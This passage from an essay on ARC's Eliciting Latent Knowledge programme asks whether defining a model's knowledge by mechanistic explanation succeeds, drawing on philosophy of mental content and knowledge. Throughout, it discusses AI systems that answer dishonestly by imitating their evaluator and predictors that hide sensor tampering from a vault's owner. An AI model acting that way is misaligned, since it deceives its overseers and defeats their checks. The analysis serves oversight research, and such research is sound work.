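Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally no matter how the probabilities in its environment change. Suppose the weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and the system learns of this. If the developers check its answers against another station, a robustly capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other measurements. An earlier theorem by two of the coauthors, Richens and Everitt, implies that, under some technical conditions, an agent's subjective model gets arbitrarily close to the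 truth as the agent approaches robust capability. So if the observations are enough to determine whether the sun is shining, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results showing that rewarding true answers can fail to make an agent honest. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the answers the evaluator would give, and is dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator, as long as the training method does not favor some of the agents that are robustly capable on the training situations over others.

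The latter result formalizes the 2021 argument that the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't prove that ELK is impossible. It doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome or rule out methods that favor honest agents based on how they compute their answers.

This approach ties beliefs to how an agent's choices change when its environment changes, so it needs no explanation of the network. It also gives a good test of what a belief is about. If we jam the gauge and the system's answers still follow the wind, they were about the wind, not the gauge. A similar test could tell a belief about the diamond from a belief about its picture. However, the developers could run the wind test only because another station measured the true wind. The vault's owner has no independent way to check on the diamond in the cases that matter, which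 is the original problem.

The theorem linking capability to a true model also applies only to agents whose decisions affect nothing in their environment except the reward. That condition fits a weather reporter better than a system that operates a vault. For a predictor that is far from optimal, such as the one that copies the last frame, we can't use the theorem to work out what the subjective model contains.

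Friedl and colleagues also assume that the subjective model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question clearly names one. They acknowledge that this sets aside the mismatch between human and AI concepts, and they ask what it would mean for a system to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its own model. This problem arises for the system that believes in viruses when its overseers ask about miasma, and for the atom simulator when the owner asks about the diamond. A mechanistic explanation could help to show which variables such a system has, but someone would still have to decide which of them, if any, the question is about.

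## Older theories that fix mental content by explanatory role

Philosophers have long faced a similar question about animals and people. Most people would say that a certain pattern of firing in a frog's brain has something to do with flies, even though the pattern has no label. Several philosophers have tried to work out the content of such a state, meaning what it is about, by asking what the state explains. One of their proposals is worded very closely to the explanation criterion, and critics have had forty years to look for flaws in it.

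### What a bee dance means

A honey bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and does a dance that varies with the nectar's location, and other bees respond by flying there. In Ruth Millikan's theory, the dancer produces a signal and the bees that respond are its consumers. Each has a biological function, which is whatever its ancestors did that explains why it exists today. According to Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Millikan holds that a signal is about the feature we must mention in the least detailed Normal explanation of how the consumer performs its function.

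A Normal explanation accounts for most of the past cases in which something performed its function. "Normal" doesn't mean usual here. Most sperm never got near an egg, but the Normal explanation of what a sperm's tail does is about the few that did. A complete Normal explanation would include everything that helped, even constant gravity. The least detailed one keeps only the conditions that mattered most to the consumer.

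Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, describes bees that find nectar by luck. There may be nectar along the route but none at the place the dance indicates. A strong wind may blow the bees onto a different patch, or the owner of a bee trap may carry them to a good site. The dance's meaning stays the same even if some ancestors also got their nectar in these ways. The dance is about nectar at the indicated place because the explanation of the great majority of past successes started with nectar there. Christiano's check for tampering similarly starts from most of the trusted cases.

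The bees also need mild weather, clean air and a sun that isn't in eclipse. A full explanation of their success includes these conditions, but the dance isn't about them. Bees don't vary their dances with eclipses, and the bees following the dance couldn't use the variation if they did. Millikan therefore counts a condition as part of the dance's content only if the producer can track it and the consumer can use it. The explanation criterion has no such restriction, so any constant that an explanation relies on would count as something the model knows.

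Christopher Peacocke noted that only some of a belief's consequences ever affect the person who holds it, which raises a problem about the belief's content. Suppose I believe something about all stars, including some so far away that nothing about them can ever make a difference to me. Why isn't my belief only about the stars that can affect me? This reduced content would explain the belief's usefulness equally well. Millikan answers that the mechanisms that produce beliefs couldn't have adjusted them to whichever consequences would later matter. She thinks the rules for beliefs about "all" come from everyday cases, such as the belief that someone has eaten all the cookies, where every cookie makes a difference.

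She also admits that "for every natural occurrence there exist innumerable correct explanations." She wants the one that covers the past cases uniformly and shows how producer and consumer worked together. These criteria identify the explanation her theory needs, but they don't show that the others are worse as explanations.

### Swampman

Millikan's theory has almost the same form as the explanation criterion but uses a different kind of explanation. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan (2021) holds that a thing's function depends on its evolutionary history rather than on what it is currently disposed to do. The explanation criterion doesn't consider history, and Christiano would have called much of what Millikan calls a Normal explanation teleological.

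In Donald Davidson's Swampman example, lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges the molecules of a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends. If content depends on history, Swampman has no thoughts when he first appears, although he behaves exactly as Davidson would. *On Swampkinds* (2014) takes up the ordinary case of a man thinking of his wife and puts a normal evolutionary history first among its features. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, looks for a compromise in which Swampman's states acquire content but content still depends on what keeps the underlying structures in existence.

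The explanation criterion implies that Swampman knows everything Davidson knew, because the same explanation would cover how both brains produce speech. That suits someone who has a finished network and no record of its training. But it also means the criterion can't appeal to the past, which Millikan relies on to exclude lucky bees.

### Dretske's jay

Fred Dretske started from what causes a state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) presents his view, a state indicates a condition if the condition holds and, under suitable background conditions, the state guarantees it. A working fuel gauge that reads "empty" indicates an empty tank. Unlike a belief, indication can't be mistaken. Suppose Joan takes a small fox for a cat. If her state is about whatever causes it, then it means "a cat or a small fox" and she has made no mistake. Dretske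 made room for mistakes by saying that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a thing can fail to perform its function.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that a brain state acquires its function of indicating something through learning. A jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. From then on it avoids monarchs. Some state of its brain indicated the butterfly, and that state came to control the avoidance because of what it indicated. For Dretske, a state means what it indicates if the indicating explains why the state came to cause the behavior. When a harmless viceroy, which looks much like a monarch, sets off the same state, the jay avoids it too.

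Dretske distinguished why a doorbell rang just now from why pressing its button rings it. It rang because somebody pressed the button, and the button rings it because an electrician wired it that way. In his account, meaning belongs to the second kind of explanation. The jay turns away today because of the physical state of its brain, and a jay whose brain was wired identically by accident would turn away too. Many critics found this disappointing, because they wanted the content of a belief to explain what the believer is doing now.

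The theory also leaves out instinct. A moth that dives when it hears a bat inherits the wiring for this through its genes, and nothing that the moth's own states have indicated explains the wiring. Dretske accepted that such states don't explain behavior in the way beliefs do. Even for the jay, it is unclear which condition explains its behavior, since the state that indicated a monarch also indicated orange wings and a certain pattern of light.

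### The frog

The standard example of this difficulty is the frog, which Allen discusses in *A Tale of Two Froggies*. Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond when something small and dark moves past, and the frog's tongue shoots out. Usually it catches a fly, but it will also snap at a lead pellet if an experimenter flicks one by. The frog has made a mistake if the cells' activity is about flies or food, but not if it is about small dark moving things.

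Suppose that the frog's ancestors snapped at 100 things: 90 flies, 6 other edible insects and 4 drifting seeds. They got 96 meals.

| What the state might be about | Snaps on which it was true | Meals it covers | Failures it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Food | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| A small dark moving thing | 100 | 96 | 4 |

"Food" explains why frogs with these cells survived, because it fits exactly the cases where snapping helped them. "Small dark moving thing" explains what sets off the tongue, because it fits every case where the frog snaps. In a pond where the only small dark moving things were flies, "food", "fly" and "small dark moving thing" would all be true on the same occasions, so counting past cases couldn't favor one over the others. Jerry Fodor argued from cases like this that natural selection can't settle what the frog's state is about, because the frog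 gets the same meals under every description.

The consumer's response to a signal narrows down what the signal is about but doesn't always settle it. *Teleosemantics* gives the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear the leopard alarm, look up for the eagle alarm and look down for the snake alarm. It counts each call as true in the circumstance where the response would help the monkey survive, so the eagle alarm isn't about snakes. But looking up is a sensible response to any danger from the air, so the response alone doesn't show whether the alarm is about eagles or about any attacker from above.

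Artiga uses dragonflies to divide the indeterminacy problem in two. Some dragonfly neurons fire only when a target of the right size moves in the right direction, and their activity steers the dragonfly onto a path that catches prey 95 percent of the time. For simplicity, suppose that the prey is always a mosquito. Horizontal indeterminacy is about which point along a causal chain the neurons represent, such as the mosquito or the light it casts on the eye. Millikan's theory handles this, because the consumer needs a mosquito to eat, and an explanation of how it got one needn't mention the light once we take the signal as given. Vertical indeterminacy is about which properties of a single thing the neurons represent. The mosquito is also small, nutritious and free of poison. Each of these properties helped, so each seems to belong in the least detailed Normal explanation.

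We could say that the neurons represent all of these properties together. Artiga thinks this replaces one problem with another, since no scientist would describe a dragonfly's neurons that way. Giving each state a single content isn't enough, because a theory on which every mental state meant "today is Tuesday" would do that too. He thinks ordinary limits on causal explanations can exclude background facts such as gravity, but not the mosquito's smallness or nutritional value.

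The explanation criterion has both problems. The diamond, the light from it and the picture on the screen lie along one causal chain, and the diamond is also a carbon crystal and an object on a pedestal. The words "must mention" don't determine which of these the model's knowledge is about, just as they don't determine what the frog represents.

### Shea's answer, and two doubts

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, narrows the choice by restricting both what needs explaining and what can explain it. The explanation must show how a system carries out its task functions, which are outcomes that it achieves reliably in varying conditions and that persist because natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival has favored them. A part of the system represents a condition if the correlation between the two explains, without relying on some further correlation,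 how the system achieves those outcomes.

The correlation between the frog's cells and a pattern of light explains how the frog gets a meal only because the light comes from something edible, so the pattern of light isn't the content. Neither is "small dark moving thing", for the same reason. That leaves contents like "fly" and "food", and Shea doesn't think a theory has to decide between every two remaining candidates. He thinks it should provide an appropriate amount of determinacy, which may not be much for a simple system. The Swampman problem also lasts less time on his theory, because Swampman would begin to acquire functions, and so contents, as he learned and survived.

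William Ramsey doubted that states like the frog's are representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he posed the job description challenge, which is to say what a state does that only a representation could do. When somebody pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and sets off the shot. The gunmaker put the pin there because it connects the two. The pin comes close to meeting Dretske's conditions, but we can explain the gun without saying that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey thought that many of the detectors neuroscientists describe are relays of this kind. Maps and internal models pass his test because a system uses them as stand-ins for the things they resemble.

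Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and other papers, raises a doubt that applies even to states that pass this test. Early vision calculates a mathematical function of the light on the retina that picks out sharp changes in brightness. We say that it detects edges because, in our surroundings, most sharp changes come from the edges of objects. In Egan's view, the mathematical description and the facts about the surroundings provide the explanation. "Edges" is a gloss that the theorist adds to connect the calculation with our interest in how an animal sees. A researcher interested in the frog's diet and one interested in its retina could therefore use different glosses without disagreeing about the frog. This is close to the reading of "must mention" on which the relevant explanation is the one that serves our purpose.

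Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that biological functions give rise to contents that can be true or false. Mann and Pain answer that Hutto and Myin overlook the difference between two things that merely vary together and a mapping that a mechanism has the function of producing.

Shea argues that content helps explain behavior. Even if we could trace a movement entirely to neural activity, we wouldn't understand why that activity leads to this behavior unless we took it to be about something in the animal's surroundings. When an animal catches a fly, for example, an account limited to what happens inside its body leaves out the fly, so it can't explain why the movement succeeded.

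This defense works less well for the explanation criterion, because an account that refers only to the weights still explains a model's outputs. The informal signs of knowledge from 2021 were closer to Shea's view, since they concerned correct predictions.

### Interpreting a whole person

Davidson and David Lewis started from the whole person rather than one signal or brain state. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's language or beliefs. Kurt holds the sentence "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. If he and other German speakers do this regularly, we have evidence that the sentence means that it is raining. But it might mean something else, and Kurt might hold it true because he has a strange belief about the weather. To get started, the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right about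 obvious things. This is called the principle of charity.

Davidson's interpreter works only from behavior. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) recounts Lewis's 1974 reply, which starts from every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks for his beliefs, desires and meanings: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." A solution has to satisfy several constraints. For example, Karl should mostly believe what we would believe with his evidence, and his actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires. Karl believes whatever the best overall solution assigns to him, and no particular part of his brain has to stand for the belief.

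This helps rule out rival explanations, because an interpretation has to fit everything Karl does. If he runs from a wasp, he might fear wasps or anything yellow, and his behavior around bananas can help us tell which. The explanation criterion applies to one behavior at a time, so it may not rule out a rival that fails to explain other behaviors.

Even so, more than one interpretation may fit everything. Davidson thought this was no more alarming than measuring temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, since the two scales record the same facts with different numbers. Lewis expected a single solution. If somebody proved that two solutions met all his constraints, he would conclude that he had missed a constraint. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he added the constraint that an interpretation should prefer more natural properties, such as being green, to gerrymandered ones,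 such as being green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Sutter and colleagues could have used such a rule to limit their mappings. However, Lewis made the large assumption that the difference between natural and unnatural properties is part of the world.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body as he places an order for shares. They would still miss a pattern if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order with different words or finger movements, with the same effect on the market. An explanation of the atom simulator that mentions only atoms misses the diamond in the same way.

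*Real Patterns* (1991) makes this more exact. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail. Dennett's examples include the Game of Life, where we can predict a glider many steps ahead without calculating the state of any cell. The shorter description may contain some errors, so two observers can find different patterns in the same behavior, one simpler and the other more accurate. Dennett thought that both patterns could be real and that no deeper fact would decide which one captured what the person believed, but that may not be a firm enough answer for someone who wants to know whether the camera is broken.

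Ned Block objected that good prediction is too weak a test of intelligence. He described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an impossibly large table. We could predict its replies well by treating it as intelligent, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. The explanation criterion excludes this machine because a mechanistic explanation would reveal the table, whereas Dennett's test, as critics usually understand it, depends only on behavior.

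### Chalmers and the thought log

Chalmers applies Lewis's project to AI. Lewis didn't regard solving for Karl as a real task, since nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers have nearly all the relevant facts about a neural network. Chalmers proposes a thought logger, a program that takes those facts and the relevant facts about the environment, and lists the system's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might show the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

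He sorts theories of content into upstream theories, based on the information a state carries, and downstream theories, based on how the system uses the state. He thinks a complete theory probably needs both. Information works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use covers abstract concepts but often leaves several contents possible. The same division applies to interpretability methods, and a probe measures information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use an example to explain why carrying information isn't enough. If somebody throws a word spelled in block letters into a pond, a person with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it.

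Causal tracing, which Chalmers groups with use-based approaches, restores parts of a damaged computation to see which ones bring back an answer. Researchers used it to find the layer that mattered most when a language model placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then altered that layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The altered model advised visitors to fly to Rome. But when a prompt started from Rome and asked which tower the city has, the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the change seems to have altered a response to certain words more than a belief. The explanation criterion is also a theory of use, so it doesn't count facts as known if they play no part in explaining the model's predictions.

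Chalmers also distinguishes what a system represents from what it believes, which the criterion doesn't do. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" in a system doesn't show what it believes, because it might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because the system might believe it, want it or merely suppose it. For example, the best explanation of a vault system's actions might have to mention a stolen diamond. The system may believe that the diamond is gone, or it may be trying to steal it. To count only the first as knowledge, the criterion would have to require that the fact play the role of a belief in the explanation, and somebody would have to define that role.

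On the usual account, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This defines belief and desire together, as Lewis did, so applying it requires looking at much of the system's behavior, not just one regularity.

A full log could also be infinite. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active or significant. He also doesn't think that attitudes offer the "unique best explanation" of an AI system's behavior. An algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but an explanation in terms of goals and beliefs is easier for people to follow, gives reasons, and captures generalizations that the algorithm obscures. If he is right, there is always a good explanation of a model's behavior that doesn't mention its beliefs, and most models would know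 very little about the world under the stricter wording of the criterion.

Chalmers considers another obstacle that the criterion also faces. Many philosophers hold that content depends partly on the environment, so a person on a planet where another liquid fills the oceans wouldn't mean water by "water". A log based only on a network's computation would then be incomplete. He suggests adding facts about the environment where people have them, and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". In the vault example, such a description would fit a good enough fake as well as the diamond.

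### The burglar's long search

These theories concern belief or content, but the explanation criterion is meant to define knowledge. Most philosophers think that knowledge requires more than true belief. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that this difference affects what we can explain.

A burglar spends a whole night ransacking a house, although the longer he stays, the more likely he is to be caught. Williamson explains this by saying that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house, which is a better explanation than saying he truly believed it. Someone might have told him that the diamond was under the bed when it was really in a drawer. His belief that there was a diamond in the house would then have been true, but he would probably have dropped it and left after finding nothing under the bed. Knowledge doesn't rest on a false step like this, so it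 is more likely to survive a long, unsuccessful search.

Critics can reply that the burglar's knowledge isn't what explains his long search. A true belief that doesn't depend on any falsehood would also explain it, and so would stubbornness, even in a house with no diamond. Knowledge doesn't guarantee a long search either, since a burglar who knows about the diamond may find misleading evidence and give up. But Williamson claims only that, across ordinary cases, we can better predict whether someone will persist by learning that he knows than by learning that he has a true belief.

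Williamson used explanation to argue that knowledge is a state of mind that we can't break down into belief and other ingredients. The explanation criterion instead tries to define knowledge by what explanations mention. To avoid circularity, its explanations have to mention the diamond rather than say that the burglar knew about it. But an account of how the burglar's brain moved his hands doesn't mention the diamond, and it would be the same if there were no diamond in the house and he were just as convinced there was one. Applied to his brain, the criterion therefore picks out a belief about a diamond, which may be false.

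In *Knowledge Is Believing Something Because It's True*, Tomas Bogardus and Will Perrin argue that someone knows a fact when the fact itself is a crucial part of the explanation of why the person believes it. Their main opponents define knowledge by what would happen in other circumstances, for example by requiring that the belief come from a method that couldn't easily have gone wrong.

Bogardus and Perrin's view accounts for a well-known puzzle. John looks at a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. A real sheep is standing out of sight, so his belief is true. He also has a reason for it, yet hardly anyone would say that he knows. On their view, he doesn't know because the hidden sheep plays no part in explaining his belief, since he would believe the same thing if the field contained only the dog.

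The burglar's case is harder. If the man who told him about the bed invented the story, the diamond doesn't explain the belief, so the burglar didn't know. But if the informant had seen the real diamond and misremembered where it was, the diamond does help explain the belief, and whether its part is crucial is a matter of judgment. Beliefs about the future raise another question, because tomorrow's sunrise can't cause what I believe today. A defender has to allow explanations that go through a common cause of the belief and the sunrise, such as the earth's rotation.

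For Bogardus and Perrin, the fact has to explain the belief, whereas under the explanation criterion the fact, or something that stands for it, has to explain what the system does. A network could meet the explanation criterion but fail Bogardus and Perrin's test if its variable for the diamond's safety had the right value by luck. To apply their test, we would need to know how the input came about and how training shaped the variable, and a mechanistic explanation of the outputs leaves both out.

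In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask how five philosophical definitions of knowledge would apply to language models. One of these, taken from Linda Zagzebski, is close to Bogardus and Perrin's. Under this definition, a model knows something if its belief is true and only an aim at the truth led to it. Fierro and colleagues admit that testing for such an aim is an open problem, but suggest that interpretability might help by separating the mechanism a model uses to recall a fact from the one it uses to guess. Another group had already discarded facts that a model gets right even without the crucial part of the question, on the grounds that it must be guessing. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half philosophers and about a third computer scientists, and found that the two professions preferred different definitions of knowledge.

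## Does the proposal define knowledge or move the problem?

A definition of knowledge usually fails when somebody thinks of a counterexample. John and his hidden sheep, for example, show that knowledge can't simply be true belief with a reason. In November 2022, Ramana Kumar complained that nobody could ever do this to ARC's approach. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center post about anomaly detection, he listed what a counterexample would need:

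- The predictor correctly forecasts a diamond that looks safe.
- The predictor "knows" that the diamond is unsafe.
- The usual explanation of safe-looking forecasts on the training data still applies.

If "the predictor knows the diamond is unsafe" just means that the usual explanation no longer applies, the last two conditions contradict each other. Kumar therefore called the approach unfalsifiable. It looked to him as if ARC had simply declared ELK solved by definition. He said he wasn't very confident of this and welcomed criticism.

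Christiano replied that ARC might never find a suitable notion of explanation, a way to tell whether an explanation applies to a particular input, or an efficient way to find explanations. He also said there might be so many sub-explanations that the detector raises constant false alarms. The research program could indeed fail in any of these ways without the definition changing. Kumar objected to the step from "no explanation separates the two cases" to "the model doesn't know", and Christiano suggested three ways to test that step.

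### What could show the approach to be wrong

One way to test the proposal is to look for a case where people judge that a model knows the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument separates them. This test works only if ARC's criterion describes what people already mean by "know" rather than giving the word a new meaning.

The copying predictor is an obvious candidate for a counterexample, because its variable t records the tampering but its usual explanation still applies. It is a counterexample for anyone who thinks it knows about the tampering. A defender of the criterion can reply that t isn't knowledge because the forecast doesn't use it, which is reasonable in one case. But if defenders dismiss every case this way because the explanation doesn't mention the fact, then Kumar is right. The test answers his charge only if defenders would give up the definition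 when faced with a convincing counterexample.

Christiano was also willing to drop "know" and look directly for undetected tampering. The question is then whether gradient descent could plausibly produce a model that carries out a coherent and complex plan to tamper with the sensors, without any heuristic argument that distinguishes the tampering from the normal reason. This removes Kumar's contradiction, because the model in the counterexample no longer has to know anything, but it also gives up the definition of knowledge.

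However, the phrase "coherent and complex plan" brings back some of the old difficulty. A search that tries random plans until a predictor like the Fermat test forecasts good readings may end in tampering that no part of the system aimed for. If such tampering counts as a failure, the test is purely about safety. If it doesn't, someone has to distinguish a plan from an accident, which is close to asking what the system knew.

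The remaining test is to try the method on networks where two mechanisms lead to the same output. Christiano's post gives several examples for language models. A character in a story may answer a question incorrectly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model thinks the character doesn't. A model may place one event at 12:03 and another at 12:04 because it thinks they are a minute apart, or because it thinks someone scheduled the later one almost exactly 24 hours after the earlier one. A good detector that has seen only one mechanism should flag the other. But to score the detector, a researcher has to establish what the model thought in each case, which is what the criterion was supposed to help with.

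Toy worlds avoid this problem. In one of Christiano's, a robot moves around a grid, pushing rocks and a diamond. Two cameras report the color of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate reports the weight of whatever is on it. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the robot's actions. The experimenter can look at the grid to see whether the diamond stayed in place or the robot pushed diamond-colored rocks in front of the cameras. In another example, a program turns 10,000 bits into a picture. When a detector reports a square in the middle, the program has usually drawn a square, but sometimes four separate lines happen to form one.

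These experiments can be scored without using the word "know", so a good result would support the detection method but not the definition. ARC also expected that people could solve them by simply training a classifier, so a success counts in favor of explanations only if the method relies on them. Christiano thought a good result wouldn't imply that the method can detect real tampering, but would be much stronger evidence than most alignment methods have, because he saw no particular reason for this one to break down at around human ability.

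Nobody has run this test on the method, because ARC has no general algorithm for finding explanations. The detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried on quirky models don't use heuristic arguments, so their mixed results aren't evidence for or against it. Christiano conceded that all three tests are hard without a formal account of heuristic arguments. He compared Kumar's complaint to evaluating the last step of a three-step plan without knowing how the first one went. That is a fair answer to the charge that the proposal is unfalsifiable, but it means that in 2022 nobody could say in advance what a failure would look like.

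### Four words in place of one

The explanation criterion defines "know" in terms of "explanation", "good enough", "must" and "invoke". This is an improvement if those terms are clearer than "know" or easier to test.

Claims to have an explanation have become easier to test. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of drawing math problems at random from a simple distribution and having GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, solve them. Anyone can run the model and measure the fraction it solves, but nobody can calculate that fraction from how the model works. If someone claimed to have an explanation, others could use it to calculate the fraction and compare the result with the measurement. There is no such check on the claim that the model "knows algebra". *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition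 of mechanistic interpretability.

Accurate predictions may not settle whether an explanation is good. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses Sutter and colleagues' finding that a flexible enough mapping makes almost any algorithm fit a network. It accepts that the network implements all these algorithms, and argues that people resist this conclusion because of their intuitions about good explanation. For one precisely stated behavior of one network at one time, it is hard to see what more anyone could want than the causal account such a mapping provides, but people are rarely interested in only that. On this view, defining knowledge by the best explanation replaces intuitions about what a model knows with intuitions about which explanations are good, and the definition can't work without those.

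"Good enough" becomes exact once somebody picks a number, such as the share of the behavior an explanation has to cover, but the criterion doesn't specify that number. For example, whether the model knew the variable t, which changed the forecast on one input in two hundred, depended on how many inputs we counted. The criterion is still an improvement, because two people who disagree about the number can see that this is where they disagree.

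"Must" is logically clear, but it is usually much easier to show that a model doesn't know a fact than that it does. One good explanation that leaves the fact out is enough to show that the model doesn't know it. Showing that the model does know it requires establishing that no such explanation exists, and even tiny networks can have thousands of rival explanations. The vault's owner would like to show that the predictor knows about the tampering, which is the harder task.

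"Invoke" combines two ideas. One is dependence, which cumulant propagation makes precise. The other is that some variable in the explanation stands for the diamond's safety, and no calculation on the weights settles whether one does. Deciding whether the explanation invokes the diamond or only a glass copy is as hard as deciding which of them the model knows about.

### Carnap and the whale

Kumar asked what progress ARC had made by replacing one undefined word with others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's general answer to this kind of question was explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. His example was the everyday word "fish", which once covered whales. Biologists needed a different concept, which Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water.

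According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap wanted a concept's replacement to be similar enough to the original to do its job, exact, useful for stating general laws, and simple. These are all matters of degree, and no replacement is the correct one. Before choosing one, we should clarify the old concept with examples, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2021 with cases that nobody would dispute.

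Carnap's own work on confirmation shows how much a replacement can achieve. A few apparent truisms about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap distinguished evidence that makes a theory likely, meaning that its probability is above some threshold, from evidence that only raises the theory's probability. Evidence that takes a theory from 1 percent to 10 percent raises its probability without making it likely. The paradox came from combining truisms about one concept with truisms about the other. Distinguishing what a predictor encodes from what it knows may help in the same way, since people who disagree about the copying predictor may be using "know" in these two different senses.

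Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, argues that how similar a new concept must be to the old one depends on its purpose. Biologists' definition of a berry excludes strawberries and includes aubergines, which makes it useless to a cook. The explanation criterion implies that the copying predictor doesn't know about the tampering, though many people would say it does. This is just as unhelpful to an owner who wants to hear everything the predictor has worked out, but it may be harmless to one who only fears that the search will favor plans that fool the camera, because a predictor that copies the last frame gives such plans no advantage.

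The criterion does worse on exactness. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, points out that the mathematical laws of probability don't by themselves give an exact concept of probability, because they leave almost all of the values open. ARC's list of properties that a good estimator should have similarly narrows the choice of estimator without determining it. Carnap wanted rules that determine when a statement using the new concept is true, so by his standard the criterion is so far only a plan for an explication. Brun sets a lower standard, that a new concept be no vaguer than the old one. He points out that *piscis* would be useful even if it were exactly as vague as "fish", because it draws the boundary in a better place.

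The remaining criterion is fruitfulness, since Carnap used simplicity mainly to choose between replacements that were otherwise about equally good. Heuristic arguments have been fruitful, and ARC has proved theorems about estimators and backdoors. But none of these theorems is about knowledge, and they would be just as interesting without the explanation criterion.

### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson objected that explication only changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap answered that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. He argued that a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument that cuts very thin slices, isn't avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife.

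Maher thinks this reply fails because the bacteriologist never had a question about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher does. People who might want a definition of what a model knows differ in the same way. The vault's owner is like the bacteriologist, since the owner wants to find out whether the diamond is safe and will accept any tool that works. The owner therefore loses nothing if Christiano drops the word "know", as he offers to do. Someone who wonders what it is for a network to know something is like Strawson's philosopher, because their question is about the ordinary concept.

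Maher argues that an exact substitute can help even this second person. Trying to state a question exactly often shows that it was incomplete, as when "Does the predictor know?" turned out to need a behavior and a set of inputs. If the exact concept agrees with ordinary judgment in other cases, we also have some reason to trust it in a doubtful one. We can sometimes translate a proof about the exact concept back into an ordinary argument. For example, the calculation for the ten sensors becomes the argument that they always agree, so something must connect them.

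Maher also explains that although a stipulated definition can't be wrong, an explication can fail, either because its author ran together several ordinary concepts or because the new concept differs too much from the old one to replace it. So Kumar was right that no case can refute the criterion as a stipulation, but the copying predictor can still show that it is a poor replacement for the ordinary concept of knowledge.

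### How much has become mathematics

The best evidence that the proposal only moves the problem comes from the tasks ARC has defined precisely. These include estimating a random network's average output, catching a planted backdoor, and finding a reason for a surprising property of a circuit. None of them requires deciding what a variable refers to or whether an outcome came about in the right way.

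Anomaly detection does require this, and nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC had begun with simple options that avoided philosophical problems, had given up on these "easy outs", and was now trying to define formally what it means for something to happen for the typical reason. That definition still didn't exist in 2026. A skeptic can conclude that researchers made each question exact only by removing the part about knowledge.

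On the other hand, exact questions can have unwelcome answers, and some of those posed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have. The proof that no efficient defender can catch every backdoor ruled out something people could otherwise have kept hoping for. ARC's claim that surprising behavior always has an explanation also has definite consequences. *Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this with the question of how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. A simple heuristic argument estimates half, assuming that even and odd are equally common and that the answer for one number tells us nothing about the answer for another. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption. The second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If it is false, ARC expects that a further argument exists that would correct the estimate.

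Other researchers can work on questions like these without taking a view on knowledge. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), for example, applies a conjecture that ARC had stated for circuits to neural networks.

Christiano also thought that ARC would make useful progress even if it could do everything except find the explanations, because it would have reduced ELK to "a purely algorithmic problem". The known cases where explanations are hard to find seemed to him to be cases where no approach to ELK would work, because gradient descent couldn't learn an honest reporter even if people supplied the right answers. If he is right, asking for explanations revealed a difficulty that ELK already had.

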